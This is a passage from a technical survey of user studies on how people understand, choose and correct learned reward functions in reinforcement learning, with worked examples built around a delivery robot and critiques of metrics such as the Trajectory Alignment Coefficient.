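the gap between the best and the worst action available. For a self-driving car, a motorway exit is an important state because missing it causes a long delay. The program records many runs of the agent, finds the states with the largest gaps, and shows each one together with the moments around it.

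The values in this formula come from the agent, which is a problem when the reward may be faulty. If the reward ignores something people care about, decisions that depend on it can look unimportant. Suppose the delivery robot can choose only between a wet and a dry route, and both take four minutes. Under the intended reward, the routes score 2 and 6, so the importance is 4. Under the learned reward, both score 6, so the importance is zero and HIGHLIGHTS would skip the decision.

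Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined policy summaries and reward decomposition in two experiments. Participants saw either important states or states drawn at random from recorded runs, with or without reward bars. Because the random states are a fair sample of what the agent encounters, the experiments also compare a fair sample with states selected for their importance. The comparison of bars with no bars is confounded because the groups with bars saw still images, while the other groups saw short videos. The study used still images for the bars because they are hard to read in a video.

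The first experiment used a simulated motorway and 127 participants recruited online. Four agents received different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the rightmost lane. An agent called Fast and Furious, for example, got 5, 8 and 1 points respectively. Participants saw eight states per agent and then judged, for each pair of reward types, which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. People who saw bars did better than people who did not, with or without HIGHLIGHTS (p between 0.014 and 0.018). The choice of states made no significant difference.

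In the second experiment, 159 people judged three agents playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man, with five states per agent. The program measured a state's importance as the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, since the game has redundant actions that always have low values. People again answered better with bars (p < 0.001). Important states also led to better answers than random ones when people saw no bars (p = 0.002), but the choice of states made no significant difference overall when bars were shown.

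Septon and colleagues had expected the combination of bars and important states to be best. They suggest that HIGHLIGHTS, which selects the important states, may have helped with two agents because each agent's priorities were close together. For one, Fast and Furious, people shown bars and important states had a success rate of 55%, compared with 44% for bars and random states, but the 95% confidence intervals (41–69% and 34–54%) overlap a good deal. For the other, which preferred eating ghosts, the rates were 31% and 20%, but important states without bars did about as well as the combination, at 30%.

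Septon and colleagues note that an agent's priorities in Ms. Pac-Man don't follow directly from the value of each reward, because the maze contains far more normal pills than power pills or ghosts. They therefore set the test's correct answers by observing each agent's values and actions over several games and deciding what it preferred. The table shows the basic rewards multiplied by the weights they gave each agent, alongside the priorities they assigned.

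| Agent | Normal pill | Power pill | First ghost | Priorities in the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pill | 1 | 5 | 20 | Normal pills, power pills, ghosts |
| Power pill | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2 | Power pills, then the other two equally |
| Blue ghost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 200 | Ghosts, normal pills, power pills |

These three agents and three reward types give nine comparisons. Someone who knew exactly how many points each item earned, and answered on that basis, would get only four right and would get all three wrong for the first agent. The experiment therefore measured how well people understood the agents' priorities in this particular maze, which is reasonable to study but differs from understanding the reward function. Someone who concluded that the first agent gets more points for a pill than for a ghost would make bad predictions in a maze with many ghosts and few pills.

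The answer key also favoured the bars, since both were based on the agents' values. In the motorway task, where the key followed the order of the rewards, the bars' advantage was statistically less clear, as one would expect if this overlap explained part of the Ms. Pac-Man result. Septon and colleagues suggest that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well, so that HIGHLIGHTS could add little.

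### Four tests of what people understood

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah proposed testing people in several ways at once, because a single test can favour one format. Their four tests ask a person to do the following:

1. Describe the reward function in their own words (free response).
2. Pick out the features it depends on from a list (feature selection).
3. Say which of two trajectories scores higher (preference questions).
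4. Show the best way to do a task (best demonstration).

Free responses have no natural scoring formula, so they need a rubric like the one in the strategy-game study. For feature selection, an obvious score is the number of features in both the person's list and the reward, divided by the number in either.

A later experiment by Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used the same kind of ratio for a ranking of the features. Let W_H be the set of pairwise comparisons that follow from the person's ranking, such as "time matters more than wet floors", and let W_G be the set that follows from the true weights. Then

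feature ranking = |W_H ∩ W_G| / |W_H ∪ W_G|.

The delivery robot's learned reward ranks the delivery first, time second and wet floors last. The careless owner, who assumes the intended 4-point penalty, ranks wet floors above time. Two of the owner's three pairwise comparisons match the learned reward's, and the two rankings together contain four different comparisons, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Random rankings of three features score 0.4 on average, so 0.5 is close to guessing.

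The formula for the best demonstration compares the person's route with the best and the worst possible ones, all scored by the true reward:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst)).

The careless owner demonstrates the dry route, which has a reward of 4 under the learned reward function, while the wet route has a reward of 6. If the worst possible trip is 20 minutes of wandering, with a reward of −10, the owner's score is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. If the two routes are the only options, the owner's score is 0. In a building with dry floors, the same owner gets a perfect score of 1. The score therefore depends on the task as well as on the person's beliefs, while the feature-ranking score is 0.5 in all three cases.

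For the preference questions, Sanneman and Shah planned to select pairs of trajectories for maximum information gain. The gain is the amount that an answer is expected to reveal about the weights w the person has in mind:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose an evaluator thinks the owner may believe in a wet-floor penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 4 points, all equally likely. Asking about a four-minute wet route and a six-minute dry one yields a full bit if the owner answers without error, because the two smaller penalties favour the wet route and the two larger ones favour the dry route. Asking about a short and a long dry route yields nothing, as the answer is the same for all four penalties.

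High-gain questions are good at exposing a misconception, but they are not a random sample of trips. If 5% of trips cross a wet floor, about 90% of random pairs consist of two dry trips (0.95²), and the careless owner gets all of these right. The same owner could score very low on a test made up of high-gain questions. The calculated gain is also zero for a question about a feature that the evaluator has not listed, such as hot coffee.

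*Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023) examines how measures of reward alignment are related to one another. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), describes four measures and an experiment that tested them on people. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together, found two. Feature alignment is how similar the person's features and weights are to the agent's, and policy alignment is how similar the resulting behaviour would be. According to Sanneman and colleagues, the behavioural measures were more weakly related to their underlying quantity than the feature measures were to theirs. They suggest that even someone who knows the reward has the added difficulty of working out the best behaviour.

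The example of the careless owner shows why two quantities are needed, because the feature score is mediocre while the behavioural score ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the building. A factor analysis can show that tests measure something in common, but not that they predict accuracy on inputs outside the experiment. Similar doubts apply to the reverse problem, in which a robot learns a person's reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora argue in *Do we use the Right Measure?* that the two main measures of how well the robot has learned can be arbitrarily bad indicators of its actual performance.

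### Weights, abstractions and workload

Sanneman and Shah set out their predictions and a plan for comparing reward explanations in 2021, and published the results a year later in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. In line with their doubts about long lists of weights, people understood the reward less well and had a higher workload when it had more features. But telling people the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards.

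Complete or nearly complete information about the reward was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which merge related features into broader concepts, led to better understanding than every other format except direct information. For complex rewards, they were also associated with a lower workload and more favourable ratings from participants. An owner with time to study the reward is therefore probably best served by the weights, while someone supervising several robots at once may do better with an abstraction.

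Direct information succeeds partly because the explanation matches the test. Someone who has just read that a delivery earns 10 points and each minute loses 1 can select or rank these features from memory, while people who watched clips have to infer the weights first. The list is less of an advantage in a best-demonstration test, since its readers still have to plan a route. An owner checking a reward for faults may need exactly what the list provides, so the advantage is real for that purpose, but it doesn't show that people can predict the robot's behaviour equally well.

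Sanneman's thesis also describes experiments that varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents did the work. People rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, possibly because each agent's plan was simpler and did not depend on the others. The thesis's overall conclusion about abstractions is the same, with the caveat that they have to suit the domain, context and user. In the 2022 experiments, researchers had grouped the features by hand, and a bad grouping could mislead people. For example, merging "wet floor" and "carpet" into "floor type" would hide a penalty that applies to only one of them.

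### Letting an algorithm choose the abstraction

Sanneman and colleagues then looked for a way to choose the groups automatically. They used the information bottleneck, a method for compressing an input X into a simpler description Z while keeping what is relevant to some quantity Y. Here X is the features, Y is the reward and Z is the group to which the features belong. The method maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z),

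where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards groups that are informative about the reward. The second is the complexity of the description, and β sets how heavily complexity counts against it. A higher β leads to fewer, broader groups. The researchers had some reason to think that this trade-off would suit people, because earlier work had found that colour words in many languages come close to the best possible balance between being informative and being simple.

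In place of the first term, the experiment measured reward distortion, because a number of bits does not show how large a person's errors would be. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible reader, who knows which group an input belongs to and guesses the average reward of that group. Take four squares with rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1:

| Groups | Complexity in bits | Distortion |
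|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 0.82 |
| {1, 0.8} and {−0.8, −1} | 1 | 0.01 |
| {1, −1} and {0.8, −0.8} | 1 | 0.82 |
| Each on its own | 2 | 0 |

The two middle rows are equally complex, but only one of them helps predict the reward. The experiment used such contrasts to separate the effects of complexity and distortion. The researchers made some groups based on the true reward and others based on something irrelevant to it. In a 5 × 5 grid, for example, grouping squares by horizontal position produced vertical strips.

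The study used two tasks, each with two handwritten rewards. In the first, people had to cross the grid and collect as much reward as possible. One reward decreased steadily with distance from a particular square, and the other gave every square a random value between −1 and 1. In the second task, people collected coloured samples whose reward depended on the amount of blue, either smoothly or in eight steps. The explanations were heat maps with one to eight regions. Afterwards, participants ranked a set of features by reward, drew their best route, and completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task is.

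After exclusions, each task had 45 participants, and everyone saw one map for each of the two rewards. The table shows rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
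| Colour, stepped | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

People understood less when distortion was high, as the researchers had predicted. When the researchers combined the two rewards in each task and allowed for differences between individuals, the link between complexity and workload was also significant in both tasks. The link between distortion and the best demonstration was significant only for the grid. The researchers offer two explanations for the weak result with colours. The first is that some people found the best route by guessing, even with a useless map. The second is that the colour map was separate from the grid where people drew their route, so they had to translate between the two.

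The very strong correlations between distortion and feature-ranking scores mostly follow from how the researchers made the maps. A highly distorted map lacks the information needed for the test. If it gives two squares the same colour, for example, nobody can tell from the map which has the higher reward. Workload and the routes people drew are more informative, because they depend on how people use the map. The evidence for any single map is limited, though, because there were 15 maps for each reward and only about three people saw each one.

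A correlation also says nothing about how high the scores were. For the grid, the fitted lines were

feature ranking = 0.35 − 0.92 × distortion

best demonstration = 1.02 − 2.19 × distortion.

At zero distortion, people would draw almost perfect routes but score only 0.35 out of 1 on the ranking. A straight line may fit poorly at that end of the range, but two tests of the same people can still give very different impressions of how well they understand a reward.

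The explanations in this study covered the whole input range, unlike those in the studies that show selected decisions. The heat map includes all 25 squares, and distortion is the average error over all of them. This average can be small even when the error on one square is large. If 24 squares have a reward of 0 and one has a reward of −1, putting them all in one group gives a distortion of only 0.038, but the reader's estimate for the last square is off by 0.96.

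### From small rewards to neural networks

Complete coverage was possible because the inputs were few enough to list. Complete coverage is also easy when the reward is linear in known features, because a few weights determine the score of every trajectory. In such cases the main uncertainty is whether people can understand and use the information.

An explanation of a neural network that scores images may be incomplete. The exact version of the information bottleneck goes through every input, and Sanneman and colleagues acknowledge that it may not scale to larger tasks. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, or about 10³⁰. Sanneman and colleagues suggest faster approximations. They also note that their method assumes access to the true reward function, which is less of an obstacle when explaining a learned reward, because the explainer already has the learned function.

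Choosing which inputs to group is harder. A grouping algorithm keeps only the distinctions that matter within its sample, so a sample of trips across dry floors would never produce a group for wet floors.

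## User studies in which people identify, choose or correct a reward

People usually study a reward function to find out what an agent is pursuing, choose the better of two candidate rewards, or fix a reward that leads to bad behaviour. Several recent studies give people one of these tasks and measure how well they do it.

### Measuring performance instead of opinion

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should judge an explanation by what people can do with it. They complain that work in the field often involves no people, and that studies with people tend to ask how confident participants feel or how well they think they understand. The answers are opinions, and may depend on the wording of the question and on who is answering. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure "actionability",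 meaning an explanation's ability to affect people's behaviour. This definition is too generous on its own, because a persuasive but false explanation also affects behaviour. However, most of the debugging tests they propose have right answers.

One of these tests is goal prediction. Researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards, explain one agent's behaviour, and ask people to pick its goal from a list. The researchers know the right answer because they wrote the rewards. The test takes some work to set up, since every goal needs its own reward function and trained agent. It also can't be used for explanations that state the goal, such as a list of reward weights.

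Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation, to show how well people do by guessing. They would also keep the questions about confidence, because comparing confidence with accuracy can show whether an explanation leaves people confident in false beliefs.

Below, "objective" is used in Gyevnar and Towers's sense, for measures that record what people do. *XRL-Bench* (2024) instead calls any evaluation by people subjective and reserves "objective" for measures such as fidelity, which need no participants. It warns that relying too much on human judgement can favour explanations for being persuasive.

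### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with 100 people recruited online. The researchers trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die quickly.

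Participants saw four kinds of explanation:

- a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training
- a description and chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

For each kind, participants answered four questions. In each question, they saw a game situation and an explanation of one agent's decision there, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. The researchers used 20 situations, five from each agent's play, and explained all four agents' decisions in every situation, so participants could not work out the answer from the situation alone. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

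The table combines the answers that people marked as "confident" and "very confident". The last column is the average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well people felt they understood the explanation.

| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
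| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 38% of those answers were right. When people rated how well they understood each explanation, they also ranked the explanations in a different order from their accuracy. They rated the next-action sentence almost as high as the video, though their accuracy with it was close to chance, and they rated the expected rewards lowest, though these came second in accuracy. For the video, confidence rose with accuracy, excluding the five answers that people marked "very unconfident". Towers and colleagues report the opposite trend for the next-action sentence, but that trend depends on nine answers at one end of the confidence scale and 48 at the other, and accuracy was flat in between.

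Accuracy also varied widely between goals. With the expected rewards, people identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time and the other three about 30% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the next-action sentence, people did best on the survival agent, at 46.5%, but they also chose survival in about a third of the questions about other agents, so some of this success came from a habit of choosing survival. The saliency maps consistently misled people, and the most popular answer was wrong for every agent.

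Only with the video did participants identify all four goals more accurately than by guessing. The video is a policy-space explanation, and the researchers had chosen goals that lead to visibly different behaviour. The study had no control group without explanations, although the next-action sentence is close to a control, since Gyevnar and Towers suggest using such a description as a baseline. Towers and colleagues add that some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, that there were only four questions per explanation, and that the agents sometimes pursued their own goals poorly.

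The test situations came from the agents' own games, and people could see the explanation while they answered. The study therefore measured whether people could interpret an explanation of a particular moment, not whether they could use it to predict anything about a different moment. The list of goals also helped people answer. An owner inspecting a learned reward has no such list and might not think of the correct description.

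### A score for agreement with a person's ranking

Someone choosing between rewards often knows which behaviour is better without knowing how to put this into numbers. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function's returns give a second ranking, and the coefficient measures how well the two agree:

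coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T_R)(P + Q + T_H)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T_R is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and T_H is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner ranks four trips in the order of the intended reward.

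| Trip | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 4 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| Dry, 6 minutes | 4 | 4 |
| Wet, 4 minutes | 2 | 6 |
| Dry, 9 minutes | 1 | 1 |

The four trips form six pairs. The learned reward puts four pairs in the owner's order, reverses one (the six-minute dry trip and the wet trip), and ties one (the two four-minute trips). The coefficient is (4 − 1) / √(6 × 5) ≈ 0.55.

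Unlike many distances between reward functions, the coefficient doesn't require a true reward. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, in endless tasks, rescaling a reward by a positive factor never changes the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, as long as the trajectories in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. Otherwise, shaping can reverse the ranking of a pair by giving one starting state a higher potential than another.

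A reward with a serious fault can still get a fairly high coefficient, because every pair counts equally. In the paper's example, a reward gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so this reward ranks it above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. This is the only disagreement among six pairs, so the coefficient is 4/6, or about 0.67.

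### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants studied a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and then chose which of two reward functions better matched the expert's preferences, making four such choices in each of three conditions. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better than those trained on the other.

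| What people saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| The same, with the coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| The same, with the coefficient and a plot of both rankings | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Both improvements over the reward functions alone were significant. With 44 choices per condition, the gap between 0.93 and 0.95 is about one choice, so there is no evidence that the plot improved accuracy. Still, 73% of participants preferred the condition that included it. Some said the plot showed which trajectories the reward ranked differently from the expert, which a single number cannot show.

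The low score in the first condition suggests that even specialists struggle to predict behaviour from a short list of weights. In 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward produced fairly competent agents and the other produced agents that were hungry almost all the time. Agents trained on the better reward averaged between 30 and 52 hunger-free steps, the others fewer than two, and the best possible policy about 96. Despite these large differences, more than half the participants did no better than chance without the coefficient.

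The high scores in the other two conditions are weaker evidence that participants understood the rewards. The researchers ranked the trajectories by number of hunger-free steps, rather than having an expert rank them, and used the same measure to decide which reward was better. A participant could therefore do well by looking only at the coefficients and picking the reward with the higher one. The study shows that the coefficient was a good guide to performance in this task and that people were willing to follow it. Most participants said it also helped them understand the rewards, but the study did not test whether it did.

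In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft should land on a pad between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of clips by hand. All participants could see how many points their current weights gave each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a lower workload.

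The difference in landings was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The five people without the coefficient had a mean success rate of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20. This is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, its average would have roughly doubled. People with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it, so the task was still slow with the tool.

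### How the score depends on the trajectories

The delivery robot's learned reward scored 0.55 on the four trips above. If the owner ranks only the three dry trips, the reward scores 1. If the owner ranks the six-minute dry trip, the four-minute wet trip and a five-minute wet trip, the reward scores −0.33 because it ranks both wet trips ahead of the dry one. The scores differ only because of the choice of trips, since the reward and the owner's preferences are the same in all three cases.

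Muslimani and colleagues (2025) warn that the coefficient may miss a fault elsewhere if the trajectories all come from one region, so they advise ranking trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. For the Hungry-Thirsty study, they took trajectories from partly trained agents and picked four at random from each of three groups, with low, medium and high scores. This ensures a spread of quality but not necessarily of behaviour, because a trajectory's score and the kind of behaviour it shows can vary independently.

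They also checked whether 12 trajectories were enough. For 54 reward functions, they compared the coefficients from small sets with those from a set of 1,200. The average correlation was 0.80 for sets of 10, 0.83 for 12, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. A set of 12 therefore gives a rough ordering of the rewards, and a set of 25 would have been noticeably better.

However, this check varied only the number of trajectories. All of the sets, including the large one, were sampled the same way, with the agent, food and water starting in the same places. If this method never produced trajectories that expose a fault, the fault would not show up in any set.

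The source of the trajectories matters for a different reason when the coefficient is used to screen new rewards. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes candidate rewards for a racing game, and a simpler version of the coefficient helps select which ones to train on. A model that can process video, rather than a person, supplies the preferences by comparing agents trained in earlier rounds. The filter therefore tests each new reward only on the kinds of driving that earlier rewards produced. If a new reward encourages a trick that no earlier agent discovered, the clips won't show it. This is the shift towards unfamiliar inputs that optimisation causes, and ranking more of the old clips would not help.

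### Correcting a reward when the robot names a feature

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses an explanation to get better training data, whereas the explanations covered so far describe a finished reward. The robot learns from demonstrations, identifies which feature it probably has too little information about, and reports that feature.

The problem they address is that demonstrations don't reveal whether someone is indifferent to a feature or just wasn't paying attention to it. Their model of a demonstrator is

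P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ), summed over all features i,

where fᵢ is the total of feature i along the trajectory, wᵢ is its weight in the person's reward, and βᵢ is how much attention the person paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the weight has no effect on the demonstrations and the robot can't learn it. An operator who cares about wet floors but is busy watching the clock may steer the delivery robot through wet and dry corridors alike, just as someone who doesn't care would.

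The method has four steps:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either optimise the feature or ignore it, and find the set of features that the person most probably neglected. A language model first removes features that are irrelevant to the task.
3. Tell the person which features the robot is uncertain about, and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
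4. Refit the reward to all the demonstrations. The old ones count for little on the named features, and the new ones count for little on the others.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee across a table. The true reward depended on four features, which were the cup's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright it was. Simulated demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features and up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. When the first ten ignored one feature, the method recovered the reward better than a method that asked about random features. When they ignored two, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

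Merker and colleagues measured recovery by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward. The test set of about 10,000 trajectories came from the same pool of randomly perturbed paths as the training set. This measure suits a robot that will choose among such paths, but a learned reward could score well on it and still be wrong about nearly all the other trajectories. For example, when the demonstrators neglected height, the learned reward scored well from the start, apparently because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to be good on height.

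Twelve people then taught a real robot arm the same task by guiding it with their hands. The researchers told them all four goals in advance, so nobody had to guess the correct reward. Each person gave demonstrations in three conditions, in which the robot just asked for them, first showed how it would currently move, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the experiment tested whether naming the feature helped but not whether the robot could find it.

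Rewards refitted after the explanation improved by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards in the test set. They got worse by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the robot's own movement. The difference was significant (p < 0.001), but only the explanation condition used the weighting from step 4. Without that weighting, the reward got worse by 0.017 in the explanation condition too. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on, which is reasonable. The benefit still depends on telling the algorithm which feature the person was asked about, and the study gives little evidence that the demonstrations would have been more useful without that information.

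Merker and colleagues had also predicted a lower workload, but the results did not support this. Average scores on the standard 100-point questionnaire were 28.1 for the plain request, 28.3 for the robot's movement and 25.6 for the explanation (p = 0.48). Moving a robot arm by hand takes the same physical effort whatever the person is thinking about. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's movement and two preferred the plain request. But those who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it was struggling with.

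The explanation also made participants less consistent on the features it left out. When the robot said the person was the source of its uncertainty, the distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as after the plain request, height 1.5 times as much and tilt 1.9 times as much. Merker and colleagues think participants were less attentive to these goals, which would fit the instruction to focus on what the robot did not understand. If the robot learned about every feature equally from the new demonstrations, it might infer that keeping the cup upright hardly matters. The weighting is meant to prevent this.

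Relaxed attention can't fully explain this, because the named feature varied even more. Its standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099 in the task about the person and from 0.062 to 0.137 in the task about the laptop. The researchers attribute this to people understanding the sentence in two ways. Some moved the arm closer to the laptop to show a safe working distance, while others kept it as far away as they could. Because these figures compare participants' averages, they don't show that any one person became less consistent. But they do show that people who are told which feature is the problem don't learn from this what the robot currently believes about it.

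### Watching the robot while teaching it

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024, *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*) got better results by showing people a learning agent's behaviour. In their study, 26 people taught an agent to navigate a grid with two goals. After every five demonstrations, the program fitted a reward and computed a policy from it. Only one of two groups then watched five trajectories the agent would follow from different starting points. Both groups saw a performance score, the percentage of states from which the agent reached a goal. They could stop once it passed 95%, or after ten rounds.

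The program chose the five trajectories to reflect the agent's successes and failures across the grid. It kept the ratio of successes to failures the same as in the full set, but rounded the number of failures up. This compromise between a fair sample and a teaching set always includes a failure if there are any, whereas five random trajectories could easily miss a rare one.

Everyone who saw the trajectories reached a score of 100%, and they needed fewer demonstrations than the other group. Six people in the other group used all ten rounds, and four of them still fell short of 100%. After the first and last rounds, participants predicted the agent's next action from five random states and its final destination from five random starting points. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five.

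| Question | Round | Without trajectories | With trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | First | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next action | Last | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Destination | First | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Destination | Last | 3.9 | 4.8 |

All four differences were significant, although the destination results exclude six people because of a data error. The comparison after the last round is not entirely fair, because each person made predictions about the agent they had taught, and an agent that always reaches a goal is easier to predict than one that sometimes gets stuck. The first round is better evidence of understanding, because neither group had received any help before giving its first demonstrations.

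This study comes closer than most to testing coverage. The explanations included samples from across the whole grid and the questions came from random positions, so a person who understood only the taught paths would have scored lower. But the questions were about the agent's policy, and the reward was a separate number for each cell, which would not apply to a different grid. Gu and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Sena and Howard, in which showing people a robot's trajectories improved their teaching only if the trajectories revealed how well the robot generalised. Trajectories from places that people had already taught, or had picked themselves, did not significantly help.

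People's opinions again did not reflect the benefit. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the agent, and the group that benefited was more certain in only one of the four sets of predictions, the destinations after the last round.

In Merker and colleagues' study, watching the robot move did not lead to better rewards than a plain request. One likely reason for the contrast is that when an agent gets stuck on a grid, the obvious remedy is to demonstrate from that place, whereas people who see a single movement of a robot arm have to work out which of four features went wrong. Gu and colleagues' participants also saw five trajectories at a time, over several rounds.

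### Success without understanding

The performance score in the grid study did not measure whether the agent went to the right goal. The researchers had told people to demonstrate the way to a preferred goal if it was close enough and to a second goal otherwise, but the score counted reaching either one as a success. An agent that always went to the second goal would have scored 100%. The rule for choosing trajectories used the same definition of success, so it would not have favored trajectories that showed this fault. The questions about the agent's destination could reveal that a person was unaware of the fault.

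Success at a task shows that a person's beliefs, together with any help they had, were good enough for the choices in that task. Suppose the delivery robot's owner can now choose between the learned reward and a revised one that subtracts 2.5 points for a wet crossing. On the four ranked trips, the revised reward scores 1 and the learned reward 0.55, so the owner correctly picks the revised one. The owner may still have no idea how large the penalty should be. Any penalty between 2 and 5 points would also score 1. With a penalty of 2.5, the robot will take a four-minute wet route, worth 3.5 points, instead of a seven-minute dry one, worth 3. The intended reward would make it take the dry route.

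The Lunar Lander study shows directly that choosing good weights doesn't require understanding. The researchers trained a program to maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient, using only the features and the same 148 comparisons. Agents trained on the program's rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards that people had tuned with the coefficient. People who adjust weights until the coefficient rises may be doing much the same thing as the program.

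Correcting a reward requires even less knowledge of it. A person who is told that the robot is unsure about the laptop only needs to demonstrate what they want, without knowing whether the current reward leaves out the laptop, gives it too much weight or draws the arm towards it.

This may be enough for someone who only wants a robot to behave well in a familiar setting. Understanding the reward becomes important when it will be used in situations that the ranked trips and demonstrations don't represent, because the person then has to notice that the score or the correction no longer applies. Researchers could test this understanding by hiding the coefficient after people have chosen a reward, then asking them which of two new trips the reward scores higher. Some of the questions could involve features that didn't come up earlier.

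## Tests that replace the human reader with a trained model

Asking people to predict the reward of new trips directly tests what they have understood, but comparing more than a few kinds of explanation this way takes many participants. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) cites a survey in which fewer than a third of papers on counterfactual explanations reported any evaluation with users, and only 7% compared competing algorithms. A test that is easier to run replaces the person with a proxy reader, a trained model that learns from the explanations and then makes predictions. Wehner and colleagues trained small neural networks for this purpose. Other researchers have given explanations to language models, and a few have checked whether the results match those from people.

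### Two trajectories and their rewards

Wehner and colleagues explain a learned reward with pairs of short trajectories, which they call counterfactual trajectory explanations. Each explanation has the form

{(t_org, r_org), (t_cf, r_cf)}.

The original, t_org, is part of a run by an agent trained on the learned reward. The counterfactual, t_cf, starts in the same state but continues with different actions. Their average rewards per step are r_org and r_cf. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2. A viewer might conclude that the reward penalises swerving, or that it penalises getting close to the other lane, and would need another pair to tell which.

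Changing a single state, as Michaud and colleagues did by hand, can produce a state that no sequence of actions can reach. It also leaves out plans that take several steps. Trajectories from a simulator avoid both problems. Wehner and colleagues show only one counterfactual for each original trajectory, so that a viewer with limited time can see more originals.

For the delivery robot, a pair could show two minutes in a wet corridor and two minutes in a dry one. The intended reward would give averages of −3 and −1, since the wet crossing carries a 4-point penalty in addition to the time penalty. The learned reward gives −1 for both. An owner who sees two equal scores can infer that the learned reward doesn't penalize wet floors.

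### Six criteria for a good pair

A viewer learns very little from most possible pairs, so a program has to search for good ones. Wehner and colleagues found nine criteria for counterfactual explanations in the literature. Their methods satisfy three automatically, and the search optimises the other six.

| Criterion | What scores well | Measure |
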